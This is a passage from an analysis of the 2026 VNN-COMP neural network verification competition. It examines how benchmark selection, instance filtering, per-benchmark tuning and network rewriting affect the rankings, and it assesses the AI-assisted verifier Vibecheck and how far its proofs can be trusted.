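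The winner, α,β-CROWN, does not appear to owe its win to the seven benchmarks its own team proposed. It averaged 92.0 on those seven and exactly 100 on the other 17. Vibecheck averaged slightly more on the seven, at 92.3, so α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck comes entirely from benchmarks that others proposed.

The seven benchmarks lower the scores of the tools further down the table. PyRAT averaged 54 on them and 84 on the rest, and they account for about half of its distance from first place. Removing all seven would change the middle of the table but leave the first four places the same. CORA would overtake NNV, and n2v would overtake Bright, which would lose the 155 points it earned on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

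Voting also gives teams a reason to choose benchmarks on which their tools are strong, and no reason to choose ones their tools can't read. The threshold limits the effect of this, because no single team can put a benchmark into the regular track or keep out one that half of the others want. A benchmark with a single vote is still scored in the extended track. But the vote favours problems that many tools can already handle. A benchmark with an unusual architecture or a new kind of query will tend to end up in the extended track, where fewer teams compete, so teams have less reason to add support for the features it needs.

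### Instances selected with one verifier

Benchmark proposers often remove instances that are too easy, and they need a verifier to identify them. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image they could verify with plain CROWN, the basic form of linear bound propagation that their tool builds on. They kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the CIFAR-100 instances, so that the benchmark might expose false proofs.

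This filtering can favour or harm a tool. It removes the problems that suit CROWN best, which disadvantages any verifier that uses only similar bounds. SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and an optimised version of it, proved none of the 400 properties in these two benchmarks. But a verifier with a different method also loses the easy problems, on which it might have scored well. The remaining problems test how much a tool gains from its more computationally intensive techniques, such as branch and bound.

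For his Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Kaulen went further and selected instances by α,β-CROWN's running time. From his 60,000 runs of the verifier on six image classifiers, he sampled ten properties per classifier: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took between 10 and 100, three that took between 100 and 1,000, and three on which it timed out. α,β-CROWN had therefore already timed out on 18 of the 60 instances. In the competition, with an average time limit of six minutes, it settled 38 of the 60 instances (63%), compared with about 95% of the original 60,000.

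A percentage from a filtered benchmark is a poor estimate of how often a verifier will succeed on ordinary properties of a similar network. Filtering also skews comparisons slightly against the tool that did it, α,β-CROWN, because another verifier may easily solve some of the properties that α,β-CROWN failed to solve. For instance, Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds for a property that α,β-CROWN had not resolved.

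Choosing instances with several different verifiers would reduce the skew but multiply the computing time. Kaulen's 2,994 timeouts alone took more than 800 hours. Random sampling would avoid the skew and give a better estimate of success in practice, but it would include many instances that every tool solves immediately.

### Tuning for known benchmarks

Teams see the networks well before they submit their tools. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for tools, though teams eventually submitted their tools in mid-July. Two months is enough to find good settings for each benchmark, and many of the networks are the same from year to year.

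Developers openly tune their tools for individual benchmarks. NNV's team writes that it tailors its approach to each one, choosing which kind of reachability analysis to run first by the size of the network and its input. PyRAT's developers said in 2025 that they could select different modes and set representations for different benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team keeps its competition entry in a separate repository and asks people to use the main version unless they are reproducing the competition results. A new user who runs a tool with its default settings may therefore get worse results than they would expect from the ranking.

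NeuralSAT is the main exception. Its developers say it needs no tuning and that they ran it on all the benchmarks without any. If so, its fourth place is a better guide to what a new user will experience than the rankings of the tools near it. Agate's developer also did almost no tuning, only reducing the batch size for benchmarks with large models.

The competition uses random seeds to guard against excessive tuning. According to Kaulen and colleagues, participants must choose their parameters before the final test sets become public. New seeds can change which images appear in a robustness benchmark, so a team can't rely on stored answers. But the networks stay the same, and so do the properties in benchmarks such as ACAS Xu.

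Whether tuning distorts the results depends on the user. A company that verifies a new version of the same controller every month can spend a week on the settings, and would want to know what a well-tuned tool can achieve. A researcher with one network to check before a deadline would rather know how the tool performs without tuning. The competition's results are currently useful only to the first kind of user. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future editions. A separate score with one fixed configuration per tool would help the second kind of user, and comparing the two scores would show how much each tool's performance depends on its settings.

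### SuperSimple and ReluSplitter

Kaulen wrote SuperSimple to find out how much of the competition a simple method can solve. It used neither branch and bound nor a GPU, and it correctly answered 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 46%. About two thirds of those answers were counterexamples.

On MalBeWare, a benchmark of malware classifiers, the baseline SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, as many as NeuralSAT and Bright. On the benchmark that CORA's team proposed, it solved 147 instances and CORA solved 140, with 21 proofs each. A high score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a tool has good algorithms. Kaulen considers a benchmark that SuperSimple almost completely solves to be of limited value for measuring further progress.

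Some benchmarks are hard for the baseline but no longer separate the better tools. Nine verifiers solved all 60 instances of LinearizeNN, while the baseline, SuperSimple, solved 15. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both scored 100 on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, so the other 11 decided which of them won. Solved benchmarks are still useful for checking whether a new version of a tool has lost an ability or started to give wrong answers, but they could do this as pass-or-fail tests instead of contributing 100 points each to the ranking.

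ReluSplitter makes old benchmarks harder by replacing stable neurons with unstable ones, so researchers don't have to collect new networks. Its developers, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, argue that many existing instances are too easy or too hard to be informative.

The small network with $\epsilon = 0.3$ illustrates the idea. Its first hidden sum, $z = x_0 + x_1$, lies between 0.9 and 2.1, so its ReLU is always active. The neuron could also be written as

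$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5 - z)\big).$$

The expression inside the outer brackets equals $z$ for every input, so the function is the same. But $z - 1.5$ lies between −0.6 and 0.6, which makes both inner ReLUs unstable. At $z = 1.5$, their relaxations allow $h_1$ to be anything from 1.2 to 1.8. The best upper bound on the score of class 0 rises from 2.65 to 2.9. Linear bounds were enough to prove that this score never exceeds 2.7 in the original network, but the verifier has to split the problem to prove it for the rewritten one.

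The 2026 ReluSplitter benchmark contained 120 instances, some original and some rewritten, with networks from ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks. The rewritten instances had three times the usual time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every instance, so the benchmark only showed differences among the other tools: ACT proved 90 properties, NeuralSAT 84, PyRAT 70, Bright 58, SuperSimple 28 and n2v 9.

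The original and rewritten networks compute the same function, so a difference in results measures how well a verifier handles unstable neurons, not the effect of a harder property or a less accurate network. The weakness is that nobody trains networks with this structure. A preprocessing step could recognise and remove the added neurons, gaining its developers points without improving the verifier on any real network.

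### Vibecheck

Vibecheck's second place is the most surprising result of the 2026 competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they created it mainly by instructing an AI model instead of writing the code. It combines mostly well-known methods: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and the slope optimisation of α-CROWN. The one part they describe as "maybe new" is a fast branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU.

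Vibecheck solved 3,108 regular instances, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, whose team has developed its techniques in a series of papers since 2018. The organisers rejected none of Vibecheck's answers, but rejected at least one from eight of the other twelve tools. nnenum, an older verifier from Vibecheck's laboratory, finished eleventh.

Public formats and benchmarks probably made this much easier. A coding model works best when it can test its own changes, and VNN-COMP provides thousands of network and query files, a time limit for each, other tools' answers from earlier years, and an automatic check on counterexamples. Without shared formats, the developers would first have had to write a converter for each benchmark. The published papers and open-source verifiers must have helped as well.

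The result also doesn't show that someone without Bak's experience could have done it. He has built verifiers for years and helps to run the competition, so he knew which techniques were worth combining and what the benchmarks require. Vibecheck also trailed α,β-CROWN on some of the newer problems. It settled 33 of the 60 instances in Challenging Certified Training, which was new in 2026, while α,β-CROWN settled 38. On isomorphic ACAS Xu, where the query compares two networks, Vibecheck settled 38 of 50 instances and α,β-CROWN settled all of them.

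It is harder to say whether people should trust Vibecheck's proofs. A verifier is useful only if its unsat answers are right, and developers who test generated code on benchmarks will mainly find the errors those benchmarks can expose. Vibecheck had no rejected answers on SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, the two benchmarks that target wrong unsat answers. That is better evidence than most tools have, but it doesn't cover operators that neither benchmark contains, such as Softmax or sigmoid. For a property that matters, a user can check whether an independently written verifier, such as PyRAT, gives the same answer on the same two files.
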